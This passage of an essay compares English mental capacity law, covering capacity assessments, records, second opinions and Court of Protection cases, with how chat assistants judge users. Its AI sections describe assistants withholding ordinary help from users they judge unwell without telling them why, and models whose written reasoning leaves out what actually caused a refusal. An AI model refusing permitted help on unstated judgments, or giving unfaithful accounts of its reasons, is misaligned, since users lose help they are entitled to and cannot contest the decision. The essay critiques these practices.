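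Collateral history can also be unreliable. Relatives may be frightened, exhausted or hoping to sell the house, records repeat old mistakes, and last winter's behaviour may not reflect the person's current capacity. In *Macpherson*, the judge gave limited weight to expert evidence based solely on papers. An assessor needs both the interview and the outside evidence, and needs to let the person respond to that evidence during the interview.

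### Showing that the impairment is the cause

An assessor who finds that someone cannot make a decision must show why. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *PC & NC v City of York Council* (39 Essex Chambers, 2013). PC, who had a learning disability, had married NC while he was in prison for serious sexual offences. She believed that he was innocent and that his previous wives had framed him. When he was due for release, the council went to court to stop them living together. The first judge, Mr Justice Hedley, accepted that PC had been able to agree to marry and could make every other decision in her life except how to conduct litigation. But he found that she could not understand or weigh the risk NC posed, and that this inability "significantly relates to" her impairment.

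The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. The Act requires the inability to be "because of" the impairment, and Lord Justice McFarlane worried that looser wording would weaken this requirement. Almost anything a person with a learning disability does could be said to relate to the disability. Hedley himself had accepted that PC's impatience to resume her marriage also played some part. Women without any impairment stand by dangerous men too, and the court has no power to protect them from that choice.

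McFarlane also asked why PC's impairment would leave her able to make nearly every other decision but not this one. Hedley had not explained this, and the evidence could not support an explanation. The professionals all thought it extremely unwise for PC to live with NC, and Lord Justice Lewison did not suggest otherwise. He said the court would have to leave her free to decide and "hope that everything turns out well in the end".

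Proving a cause does not require a formal diagnosis. The doctors who assessed R called her presentation "unusual" and "baffling" and could not agree on a diagnosis. MacDonald held that, under the Act, the evidence need only show that an impairment or disturbance causes the inability. He accepted a psychiatrist's view that R probably had a learning disability, which prevented her from retaining the information long enough to weigh it. He thought that if a diagnosis were required, assessors might find one and forget to prove that it caused the inability.

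### What the record must contain

The doctors' notes on R were so brief that MacDonald had difficulty establishing what anyone had told her. Dr Zacharia admitted in evidence that "we are not good at writing capacity verbatim", and that more detail would help, especially when professionals disagree. MacDonald agreed, but he recognised that clinicians carry out a great many assessments every day and that a highly detailed analysis each time would be too onerous. He set a minimum of four things, each of which can be short:

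- the decision the person has to make
- the information relevant to it
- how the assessor conveyed that information
- what happened when the assessor did so.

Theis went further in CT's case. She did not want to add to "the growing industry of checklists", she wrote, and then adapted one from the lawyers' submissions. In plain words, assessors should:

1. Apply the presumption, the duty to help and the rule about unwise decisions equally to people with mental impairments.
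2. Beware of the wish to protect, and of treating disagreement as a symptom.
3. Decide whether the person can make the decision before asking about an impairment.
4. Rely on evidence about this person and on the legal criteria, without judging the person or the wisdom of the outcome.
5. Remember that insight is a clinical idea and capacity a legal one, so that someone may lack insight into their condition and still be able to decide.
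6. Treat a lack of insight as possible evidence of an impairment, never as proof.
7. Apply the words of the Act as they stand. They do not require insight into one's own impairment.
8. Identify the relevant information afresh in each case, including what the decision is, why it is needed and the likely effects of each choice or of none.
9. Share this information and help the person understand it.
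10. If they rely on a lack of insight, record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to decide.

The last item matters most for the record. "Lacks insight" can mean that a patient denies having a tumour, underestimates how often she falls, or simply disagrees with her consultant. Unless the assessor writes down which of these it means, nobody can check whether it is relevant to the decision.

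Theis also praised the form that Lambeth's social workers used. It took them through the decision, the relevant information, the help they had given, the options they had discussed and each part of the legal test. Some of the clinicians' assessments were less structured. The form's structure meant that a reader who disagreed with the social workers about CT could find the step where they went wrong. Theis left open whether they were right.

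Emergencies call for less detailed explanations. A confused patient who is bleeding heavily may die while a doctor spends twenty minutes on a fuller explanation, even though the patient would have wanted to be saved. The Act requires only practicable steps, and fewer are practicable in ten minutes than in a week. The Code of Practice accepts a quick explanation only when the situation is urgent. An emergency finding covers one decision at one time, so the doctor has to reassess capacity when the next decision comes up and the patient is more settled.

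The records in R's, CT's and J's cases were all criticised in some respect, but such cases reach court because something has gone wrong or people disagree, so we can't judge the ordinary record from them. A broader sample comes from the United States, where a court that finds an adult incapacitated can appoint a guardian. Moye and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Evidence in Guardianship of Older Adults Is Inadequate*, reviewed 298 guardianship files from Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Colorado. The clinical evidence was best in Colorado, which had gone furthest in reforming its guardianship law, but important information was often missing, such as what the person could still do. Three states are too few to show that the reforms caused the difference, though clinicians may well write more when the law requires more.

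### What a chat assistant has instead

In AB's case, good cause for concern should have led to an assessment. With a chat assistant, a similar concern can lead directly to limits on help. Some assistants ask questions first, and asking what the user is planning may clear up a misunderstanding. But the assistant doesn't usually say that it is judging the user's state of mind or that her answers will affect what help she gets. By Hayden's standard, this omission alone would gravely undermine any conclusion about her capacity.

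A serious objection to telling users which remarks bring up a helpline is that they will learn to leave those remarks out, and someone planning suicide has a strong reason to do so. Patients can hide things from psychiatrists too, but psychiatrists can call the patient's family, which is one reason they can be open about what they are doing.

A chat assistant normally has only the user's account, with no relative to call and usually no other way to verify it. If the user says that her doctor has approved a dose, or that her family is plotting against her, the assistant has to decide whether to believe her. A provider could try to contact relatives, but for most requests that would intrude on the user far more than a cautious answer would. So carelessness doesn't fully explain the lack of collateral history, and better engineering won't easily fix it.

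Interviewers can overestimate or underestimate a person's capacity, and text also makes both mistakes more likely. A user with frontal lobe damage may write a lucid plan for living alone, and the assistant cannot see the unopened post or the missed tablets. Another user who writes in fragments about surveillance and the state may have an ordinary question about a tenancy and understand the answer.

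A capacity assessor explains the risks of a medicine and then finds out whether the patient can use the explanation. A chat assistant may instead judge first and withhold the explanation because the user seems unwell, so she never gets the chance to show that she can use it.

A provider might reply that its records are much better than the ones in these cases. It can keep a full, timestamped transcript of a conversation, and some assistants also remember earlier conversations. MacDonald could not work out what the doctors had told R. With a transcript, he could have read their explanations and her answers, which would largely have met two of his four requirements. This is a real advantage, and hospitals might benefit from similar records.

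But stored conversations are mostly the user's own account. If she said in March that she takes her tablets and says so again in June, both statements come from the same source. An assistant might learn something from a change in how she writes over several months, much as the psychiatrists learned from comparing past and present decisions, but that wouldn't show whether she is taking the tablets. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs, are closer to a clinical note, but they too draw on the user's conversations with ChatGPT.

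A transcript also lacks a statement of reasons. It contains the user's message about not sleeping, her question about flights and a reply that lists no flights. It does not identify which decision the assistant thought she was unable to make, which remark was decisive, or why the assistant attributed her plan to illness rather than enthusiasm. A critic can guess at the reasons, but the provider can always say they were different.

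The appeals in this area succeeded because judges had put their reasoning in writing. Hedley wrote "significantly relates to", and the Court of Appeal could point out that the Act requires more than that. In CT's case, the first judge expanded his draft after the lawyers asked for further detail. Theis could then see from the finished judgment that the first judge had treated CT's impairments as something CT had to weigh. If the appeal courts had had only recordings of the hearings, even complete ones, they would have had to infer these mistakes.

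Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is an unreliable substitute for the missing statement of reasons because it often omits things that influenced the answer. For example, a model may write a sensible paragraph about the user's welfare that leaves out what actually produced the refusal.

People's stated reasons can also be rationalisations. Hayden thought that J's assessors had wanted J to stay in the unit and had found incapacity to fit that aim. But because they had written down "lack of insight" and "inflexibility of thought", Hayden could ask what in J's own words supported those reasons, and he found the answer vague and unsatisfactory. An assistant could similarly tell a user, in a couple of sentences, what it is holding back, which of her remarks led it to do so, and what it has assumed about her. Those sentences might not faithfully describe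 the computation behind the refusal, but she could at least reply, for example, that she has slept well since Tuesday and that the flight is for her brother.

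## Second opinions and the right to object

A user who disputes a chat assistant's assessment of her usually has to raise the dispute with the same model that made it. If the model treated her travel plan as a symptom, it may treat her objection as one too. In a capacity dispute, the law can provide for a second opinion from someone else.

A second opinion can catch errors in the first assessment. A new assessor may notice that the patient had a fever that day or misheard the question. A second opinion also guards against bias, because the first assessor may have been influenced by a hospital that needs the bed or a son who wants to sell the house. A colleague from the same ward can spot a mistake but works for the same hospital, while an outside doctor is independent of the hospital but may know far less about the patient.

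### An objection that suspends the finding

In the United States, the rules on incapacity vary by state. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is a model statute that has force only in states that adopt it. It allows patients to suspend a finding of incapacity by objecting to it, a power the Mental Capacity Act does not give them.

The Uniform Act presumes that adults have capacity, and a health professional can rebut that presumption only through a finding made in the proper form. Physicians and psychologists may make the finding, and states can add physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers who have the right training. Any other professional responsible for the patient's care may make it only if a treatment decision can't wait and none of these professionals is available. The patient's relatives, partner and surrogate (the person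 who would decide for the patient) may not make the finding, which excludes the people most likely to have a stake in it.

The assessor must examine the patient at the time, in person or, where state law allows it, by video call, and can't simply adopt a colleague's examination. A diagnosis or prescription is at most evidence of incapacity. The assessor then signs a record with an opinion on the cause, nature, extent and likely duration of the incapacity. If a patient is delirious from an infection and the infection clears, the finding lapses, and anyone who still doubts her capacity has to start a new assessment.

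As soon as is reasonably feasible, a professional responsible for the patient's care must tell her about the finding. She can object aloud, in writing or by any other act that makes her objection clear. She doesn't have to fill in a form or give reasons. Staff must note the objection and its date in her medical record, and from then on they must treat her as having capacity unless:

1. she withdraws the objection
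2. a court finds that she lacks capacity
3. her condition requires a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm
4. another authorised assessor, who is not a relative or partner of the first, confirms the finding.

The Uniform Act's 1993 predecessor did not address patients who disagreed with a finding of incapacity. Some states require two professionals for every finding, whereas the 2023 Act requires a second only when the patient objects. This saves a great deal of clinical time, but a patient who is too frightened or deferential to object gets only one assessment.

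If the patient is asking for life-sustaining treatment, two findings of incapacity aren't enough for doctors to withhold or withdraw it. Unless she withdraws her objection, a court must also find that she lacks capacity. The patient, the hospital or anyone with an interest in her welfare can petition the court, which must appoint a lawyer for her or a guardian ad litem, who represents her interests in the case. The court may find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the English balance of probabilities.

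Delaware, Utah and Oklahoma have enacted the Uniform Act. Delaware's governor signed it on 30 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024). Utah was the second state to enact it, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Utah's version of the right to object, published by Justia, closely follows the Uniform Act's. Utah's section on court review took effect on 1 January 2026 (Utah Code's *Judicial review of finding of lack of capacity* (2025)). Oklahoma's governor approved a version in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to BillTrack50's *OK HB1687* (2026).

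States can change the Uniform Health Care Decisions Act when they adopt it. Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) points out that an Oklahoma hospital that refuses a treatment request must keep treating the patient until a transfer, while Delaware and Utah limit the transfer period. A commission of the Colorado General Assembly postponed the Act to its 2027 agenda after the state's hospital association opposed it.

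New York protects patients who have appointed a health-care agent better than the Uniform Act does. Under the statute that FindLaw reproduces, a patient's objection prevails unless a court finds incapacity, so a second doctor cannot override it. But the rule must also send some fairly routine disagreements to court.

### Who has to decide in England

The Code of Practice under the Mental Capacity Act gives the decision about capacity to whoever will act on it. A surgeon may ask a psychiatrist whether a patient can decide about an operation, and in a difficult case probably should, but the psychiatrist only advises. The surgeon who intends to operate has to reach their own conclusion about capacity and answer for it.

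This rule keeps an expert's general impression from replacing the legal test. The psychiatrist may be an expert on schizophrenia but know little about the operation, which is what the patient has to understand. But the rule also leaves the finding to someone who has already recommended a course of action. A patient who disagrees can ask for another opinion and, if that fails, go to the Court of Protection, but her objection doesn't suspend the finding in the meantime. Separate assessors become involved before a patient is deprived of her liberty.

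### Two doctors from the same hospital

In *X v. Finland* (2012, BAILII), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether two doctors were enough if both worked for the hospital holding the patient. X was a doctor who had once been head physician of a mental hospital. She faced criminal charges connected with the alleged kidnapping of a child, and a court ordered a psychiatric examination. After about three months, the examining doctor concluded that she had a delusional disorder, and an independent board ordered involuntary treatment.

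The Court accepted that stage of the procedure but objected to what happened five months later, when the hospital's head physician extended X's confinement based on a statement from another physician at the same hospital. She had no right to an independent psychiatric opinion, which the Court considered an important safeguard against arbitrary decisions, and she could not start a review herself. The order for her care also allowed her doctors to medicate her by force, and she could not ask a court to stop them. The Court found violations of Article 5, which protects liberty, and Article 8, which protects private life, and awarded her €10,000 for the harm, plus costs.

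The Court did not decide whether the hospital's doctors were wrong about X. She alleged that they had kept outside doctors away to protect a mistaken diagnosis, and that the hospital moved her to an open ward very soon after two independent doctors saw her. The Finnish government replied that a later examination in her favour deserved little weight because she had refused to give the examiners her earlier records. That objection is fair whether or not the diagnosis was right, since an outside assessor who hasn't read the file can easily miss things. But reading the file first may lead the assessor to adopt the conclusion she is supposed to test.

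Finland was slow to change. *Legal Safeguards in Deciding on Involuntary Psychiatric Care* (Valo, 2013) reports that Finland's Supreme Administrative Court at first disregarded the judgment. According to the Council of Europe's *Finland new safeguards for decisions on extension of confinement in mental hospital*, patients gained a right in 2014 to request an independent opinion before their confinement was extended, and Finland amended its law again in January 2024. Finland lost again in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of H.H. v. Finland* (2025), this time for refusing a patient an oral hearing.

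The Uniform Act would not have given X the independent second opinion she lacked, because it lets a colleague of the first assessor confirm the finding. But the Act governs treatment decisions, not months of confinement, so a less independent check may be easier to defend.

### How often a second doctor changes anything

England has collected figures on outside opinions for years, although they concern treatment, not capacity. After three months, a hospital needs a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor to keep medicating a detained patient who does not or cannot consent. Electroconvulsive therapy can also require one. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care regulator, appoints these psychiatrists, who reach their own conclusions.

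CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* records 10,851 completed requests with a known outcome. Visiting doctors approved 79% of treatment plans unchanged, changed 17% slightly and 3% significantly, and issued no certificate in 2% of cases. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that 77% of plans were unchanged the year before.

CQC takes the changes to one plan in five as a sign that the safeguard matters. It probably does, but the 79% of plans left unchanged are hard to interpret. Most of the plans may have been good. Some may have been good because the clinician knew an outsider would read them. The visiting doctors may also have deferred to colleagues who knew the patient better, particularly as most consultations take place online. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to assess the same patients without seeing the original plan.

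Delay weakens the safeguard more clearly. Hospitals cancelled 27% of the 15,999 requests in 2024/25, most often because the patient had already gone home. Some of those patients may have been treated throughout their stay without an outside opinion. Patients on community treatment orders, which impose conditions on them outside hospital, waited an average of 94 days. Among detained patients, Black or Black British people waited an average of 21 days, compared with 16 for White British people. CQC does not yet know why, since the doctors can't see a patient's ethnicity when they take on a request.

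### When two assessors make the same mistake

A second opinion gives less protection if the two assessors tend to be wrong about the same people. Suppose each assessor wrongly finds incapacity in 10% of the people who have capacity. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1% of those people (10% × 10%).

The correlation r measures how far their mistakes go together. It is 0 if one assessor's mistake gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they are always wrong about the same people. Score each assessor 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each score then has an average of f and a variance of f(1 − f), and r is the amount by which the chance of a shared mistake exceeds f², divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

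Probability that both are wrong = f² + r × f(1 − f)

Dividing by f gives f + r(1 − f), the chance that the second assessor repeats a mistake the first has made. The table uses an f of 10%.

| Correlation r | Both assessors wrong | Second assessor repeats the first one's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second opinion corrects fewer than one mistake in five.

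Two assessors' mistakes can be correlated even if the assessors never meet. Suppose that a fifth of people with capacity have a manner that misleads each assessor half the time, and that assessors never misjudge the rest. Each assessor still misjudges 10% of people with capacity, but both misjudge a quarter of the misleading fifth, or 5% of the total, which makes r about 0.44. J, the boy who called education indoctrination, might have struck a second social worker as oddly as he struck the first. A second assessor would help such a person more by gathering different evidence than by repeating the interview.

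Requiring two findings also misses more people who lack capacity. If each assessor recognises 90% of them, and the two assessors miss people independently, both will recognise only 81%. The other 19% would keep the power to make decisions they lack the capacity to make. The Uniform Act leaves some of this risk in place, but it makes an exception for emergencies and keeps the court as a last resort.

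### Asking the same model again

A provider could have its model judge each user twice before restricting anything. Both judgments would rely on the same training, rules and conversation, so they would probably be highly correlated. At the model's least random setting, the second judgment would normally repeat the first.

Repeated queries can be somewhat useful when the model's output is more random. Suppose a provider reruns the request from the user who hadn't slept and wanted a flight to Iceland. If the model withholds the flights in six runs out of ten, the provider learns that the case is borderline. Withholding them in all ten shows that the model is consistent, but it could be misunderstanding her every time.

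A model from another company might be more independent, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models from several families all used one of the same two metaphors for time. Neither result concerns judgments about vulnerable users.

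Models from different companies can also disagree sharply. In Lee's tests, GPT usually helped a distressed user shop for a luxury handbag and Claude never did. This difference seems to reflect what the companies want more than how well the models read people. A user who takes her question to a rival assistant may therefore get a real second opinion, although it won't lift a restriction on her original account.

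A second opinion protects a person when both assessors must agree before anyone overrides her. But a provider worried about missing a suicidal user has good reason to let either of two monitors trigger a limit. If each monitor wrongly flags 10% of the users who are fine (f = 10%) and their errors are unrelated, 19% of those users would face a limit, nearly twice as many as with a single monitor.

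The English rule about experts suggests a modest improvement: the model that writes the answer could treat a classifier's flag as advice and check how it relates to the particular request before withholding anything.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots discourage users from objecting. A chat resembles a cooperative exchange of questions and answers, so users may not realise that they can contest a reply, and those who try may need some skill at prompting. But typing "you've got me wrong" is about as easy as objecting to a doctor aloud. Under the Uniform Act, an objection changes how staff must treat the patient until someone else confirms the finding. An objection in a chat has no such fixed effect, because the same model interprets it like any other message.

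### Trusted Contact

The nearest thing to a second opinion in ChatGPT is the human review in Trusted Contact, a feature that alerts someone close to a user who seems to be at serious risk of suicide. Adults have been able to nominate one contact since May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the nominee must accept within a week for the feature to take effect.

If automated monitoring then detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify her contact. OpenAI said at the launch that ChatGPT also encourages her to get in touch with that person herself. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way. It contains no transcript, and in its sample message OpenAI acknowledges that the system may have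 misread her.

Here the monitor and a human reviewer must both agree before anything happens, which protects users. A reviewer may well recognise song lyrics or a dark joke that the monitor flagged by mistake. But reviewers judge the same conversation, so misleading messages may mislead them too. They also work on OpenAI's behalf, which makes them a weak check on the company's interests. OpenAI describes no step at which the user can respond to the reviewers. She can remove her contact in the settings at any time, which might serve as a crude objection if she acts quickly enough.

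The feature's strongest point is that users consent in advance. This resembles the Uniform Act's advance mental health-care directive, in which people record, while they are well, what they want to happen in a crisis. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that people in her peer support groups had asked to be able to choose someone while they were thinking clearly.

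Users would first have to know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, nor did a colleague who opened a new account during the reporting. When the reporter asked the voice assistant about the feature, it suggested she might be thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after she pressed it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

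Only a handful of journalists found this problem, but it is a real one for a safeguard that depends on choosing in advance. Whiteside found the steps simple but said she might have struggled with them if she had been very upset. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

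### Age prediction and its appeal

ChatGPT gives adults whom it mistakes for children a more definite way to appeal. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a model that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or there is too little information for a confident prediction, ChatGPT applies teenage settings, which restrict graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and some other material.

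An adult can see in the account settings whether these limits apply. She can remove them by verifying her age with a live selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

This is a better second opinion than another query to the same model because it relies on different evidence. The prediction model may classify an adult who chats late at night about homework as a teenager, but her passport will still show the right date of birth. However, she has to hand over a photograph of her face or an official document because of a guess based on her habits. The method also works only because a document can prove age, and people have no similar document to show that they aren't manic.

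OpenAI launched its age-prediction system without publishing how often it mistakes adults for minors. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so wrongly flagging even one adult in a hundred would affect millions of people. Even if OpenAI published the number of successful appeals, that figure would undercount the errors, because many adults would rather put up with the limits than send a selfie.

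### What the law gives a restricted user

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a company can make a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

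For a chat user, the main obstacle is showing that a decision's effect is "significant" under Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation's examples are recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of online credit applications. One withheld answer about a medicine will rarely be as serious. A lasting restriction might be, and losing an account needed for work is a stronger case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and held that the human involvement Uber relied on was little more than symbolic.

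Trusted Contact's messages, such as one to a user's sister, probably fall outside Article 22 because trained people review every alert. Withheld answers also fall outside it, but because too little is at stake.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Companies now have more freedom to make significant decisions this way if they inform the person, let her respond, and allow her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A flag for possible mania is quite plausibly health data, so a suspension based on one could fall under the stricter rules in both the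 UK and the EU.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users ways to contest restrictions on their content and accounts. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account. Article 20 requires online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Very small companies are exempt from the duties on complaints and disputes.

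These duties fit a chat assistant badly because a private chat, unlike an online platform, does not spread its users' information to the public. The duty to give reasons applies when a company restricts someone because her content is illegal or breaks its terms. A user who mentions her depression has not written such content, so she may have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone the company suspends for abuse.

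| Law | Refused answer | Restricted account | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Rarely covered, because the effect is small | Possibly, if the limit is lasting and serious | More likely, especially if the user's work depends on the account |
| UK rules, Articles 22A to 22D | Rarely, for the same reason | Possibly, with stricter rules if the decision relies on health data | More likely, again with stricter rules for health data |
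| Digital Services Act: reasons | No | Only if a hosting service acts over illegal content or a breach of its terms | On the same condition |
| Digital Services Act: complaints and outside disputes | No | Only if the service is an online platform and acts on those grounds | On the same condition |

ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act has depended on its search function, which OpenAI reported had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. The threshold for a "very large online search engine" is 45 million, and in early 2026 the European Commission was still considering whether to designate it as one. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society and undergo outside audits. The Act's duties on complaints and disputes apply to platforms, so designation as a search engine would not by itself give a restricted user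 an appeal.

An older part of data protection law may help her more. In the EU and the United Kingdom, people can generally ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected, however minor the consequences. Subject to some exemptions, a ChatGPT user could ask for any safety summary OpenAI has stored about her. If it recorded that she had stopped taking her tablets when she had only asked what would happen if she did, she could ask OpenAI to correct it. She would find it harder to correct an opinion, such as a suicide risk score, because the company could reply that it had accurately recorded its system's assessment.

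## Review by a court

A judge in the Court of Protection can hear two psychiatrists say that a patient lacks capacity, disagree with both, and refuse the order the hospital wanted. A chat user can ask a company to correct a false fact in its records, but she has little chance of overturning its opinion of her.

### From application to order

Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Taking capacity seriously* that at least 95% of applications to the court are uncontentious and need no hearing. Typically, someone needs to manage the money of a relative with dementia, and nobody objects. Disputes about where a person should live, whom they may see or what treatment they should have are much rarer.

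The applicant in those disputes is usually the council or NHS body responsible for the person's care. It has to file evidence of incapacity on a set form, which a doctor, psychologist, social worker or nurse can complete.

A final decision may take months, and the person may be in danger now. Section 48 of the Mental Capacity Act therefore lets a judge make interim orders if there is "reason to believe" that the person lacks capacity and it is in their best interests to act without delay. For the court's first decade, judges asked only whether the evidence justified a reasonable belief that the person *may* lack capacity, a test that almost any worrying assessment would meet. In 2020 Mr Justice Hayden, who had refused an interim order in J's case, told them to apply the section's own words. A low threshold allows the court to gather better evidence, but it can also keep a person out of her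 home for months before anyone has proved that she lacks capacity.

The person does not automatically become a party to the case or meet the judge, although since 2015 the court has had to consider at the start how they can take part. If they can't conduct the case themselves, a litigation friend does it for them. This is often the Official Solicitor, a public official who steps in when nobody else can. A litigation friend acts in the person's best interests and need not argue for what the person wants. The Official Solicitor can concede that the person lacks capacity while the person still denies it.

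The judge takes an active role and decides what evidence the court needs. The parties normally instruct one independent expert jointly, whereas in other civil cases each side may hire its own. The expert advises the judge, who makes the decision. In a 2011 case about a man with Huntington's disease, Mr Justice Baker said that clinicians who know the person may be at least as helpful as the independent expert, but may also feel drawn towards the safest outcome.

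Some judges hear from the person in court, and others visit them in hospital or a care home. The official purpose of a visit is to let the person express their wishes and feel part of the case, not to gather evidence. Ruck Keene and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes learn something about the person's capacity on these visits. If so, the other parties have no way to challenge the judge's impression.

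The party asserting incapacity bears the burden of proof, so the person keeps the decision if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the applicant succeeds, the judge can declare that the person lacks capacity, make the decision for them or appoint a deputy. If the applicant fails, the court has no power under the Act over that decision, however dangerous it looks.

The losing side can usually appeal only with permission, and must show that the decision was wrong or that a serious irregularity made it unjust. PC won her appeal and was free to live with her husband. Another person lost an appeal to leave a care home, and a mother lost her appeal against a finding that her daughter could consent to sex.

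### Section 21A and the wish to protect

Councils can authorise a deprivation of liberty in a care home or hospital without going to a judge. Section 21A of the Act lets the confined person, or someone acting for them, ask the Court of Protection to change or end the authorisation. The judge can then examine whether the person lacks capacity and whether the confinement is in their best interests.

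People rarely start a case about their own capacity except under section 21A. Of the 37 first-instance disputes that Ruck Keene and colleagues studied, the person whose capacity was in dispute brought seven, all under that section. The researchers doubt that people living in the community have a meaningful way to challenge an assessment.

One such challenge led to the best-known warning about protective professionals, which 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* reproduces at length. KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. She wanted to leave a nursing home for her rented bungalow. At the bungalow, she had used her emergency call service 1,097 times in about six months and often failed to eat and drink. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals agreed that she lacked capacity to decide where to live. KK disagreed in a written statement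 and then in person.

Baker sided with KK. The council had never described the full package of care she might have at the bungalow, so nobody had fairly tested whether she could weigh up going home. He also thought some of the evidence had ordinary explanations, such as her wanting someone to talk to at night and being fussy about food. Earlier that year she had skipped her daily visits to the bungalow because of the weather, which to Baker showed that she could consider consequences. She said frankly that if she fell and died at home, so be it, and he took this as evidence that she understood the risk.

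Baker saw a danger that the professionals had given too much weight to their own views of the woman's physical safety and too little to her views of her emotional needs. An assessor who does this can easily mistake a person who cares less about safety for one who can't think about it. Baker extended the warning to judges and also cautioned them against sympathy for an old woman's wish to go home.

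KK won only in part, because Baker held that the nursing home had not deprived her of her liberty. But 39 Essex Chambers think the case might have gone very differently if she had not been able to give evidence.

### The patient who refused dialysis

Mr Justice MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, had to decide a closer case in a day. C, a woman of about fifty, had badly damaged her liver and kidneys in a planned suicide attempt. She needed four hours of dialysis three times a week. One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85% to 95%, but said it would fall below 20% if they had not recovered after three months. Without dialysis or some recovery, she would probably die within five to ten days.

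C refused to continue treatment. The hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity and to authorise treating her by force, which would have meant sedating her almost to unconsciousness each time.

C and her family said she had lived for her looks, men, money and a life that "sparkles". In the past year she had been treated for breast cancer and had lost her partner, business and home. She did not want to be old or poor. Her two elder daughters believed that she understood her choice and that it was entirely in character.

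Three psychiatrists gave evidence:

- Dr R worked at the hospital and had assessed C several times. Dr R concluded that C could not use or weigh her good prognosis, because she rigidly insisted that the time for recovery had passed and could not imagine getting well. Dr R tentatively blamed a personality disorder, but accepted that C's beliefs might be the cause.
- Professor P gave the hospital a second opinion after an hour with C and an hour with her daughters. Professor P agreed that she lacked capacity and diagnosed histrionic personality disorder.
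- Dr Stevens, whom the hospital and family had jointly instructed, diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder but found that C had capacity.

The majority view that C lacked capacity was weaker than it looks, because Professor P had discussed C with Dr R and read Dr R's draft report. But Dr Stevens's report was poor. It did not explain how he had reached his conclusion or what he had asked, and the only words of C's that it quoted were spoken after she had taken an opiate painkiller.

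Both psychiatrists who found incapacity had assumed that C was rejecting consistently good news. MacDonald read in the medical notes that one doctor had spoken only of a "possibility" that she would get better, another had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take, and her kidney specialist had called the prognosis uncertain. On other days she heard much more optimistic predictions, including that she could "be out with a drink in your hand by Christmas". Some of what Dr R took for distorted thinking was a fair reading of what C's doctors had told her.

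C had also accepted the good prognosis when talking to other people. On 10 November she told Dr R that she had only "a tiny sliver of hope", but that day she also told Dr Stevens that she knew she could get better and didn't want to. One daughter explained that C spoke differently to people she considered on her side, and that Dr R was not one of them.

The legal issue was whether C was unable to weigh her prognosis or had weighed it and given it no weight. Only the first is incapacity. MacDonald found that the evidence fitted the second better, since C had given several other reasons, including pain, exhaustion and a long-standing fear of spending her life on dialysis. He was concerned that Dr R had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", which many patients who agree to treatment don't have.

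He dismissed the hospital's application because it had not proved its case. Even if it had shown that C could not weigh the information, he would have found it hard to say that a personality disorder, rather than stubbornness, was the cause. He called the case finely balanced and accepted that others could reasonably read the evidence differently, so the burden of proof mattered a great deal. He also said her doctors could keep trying to persuade her. C died later that month.

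Giving a fact no weight is hard to distinguish from being unable to weigh it, because both can lead to the same refusal. In C's case, her daughters' evidence about her values helped the court tell them apart. Lawson, in *The CoP Guide*, cites a 2023 case in which the court reached the opposite conclusion. JM, who also faced a decision about dialysis, did not understand that his kidneys would never recover, and Hayden found that this distorted belief rebutted the presumption of capacity.

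### Forty disputes

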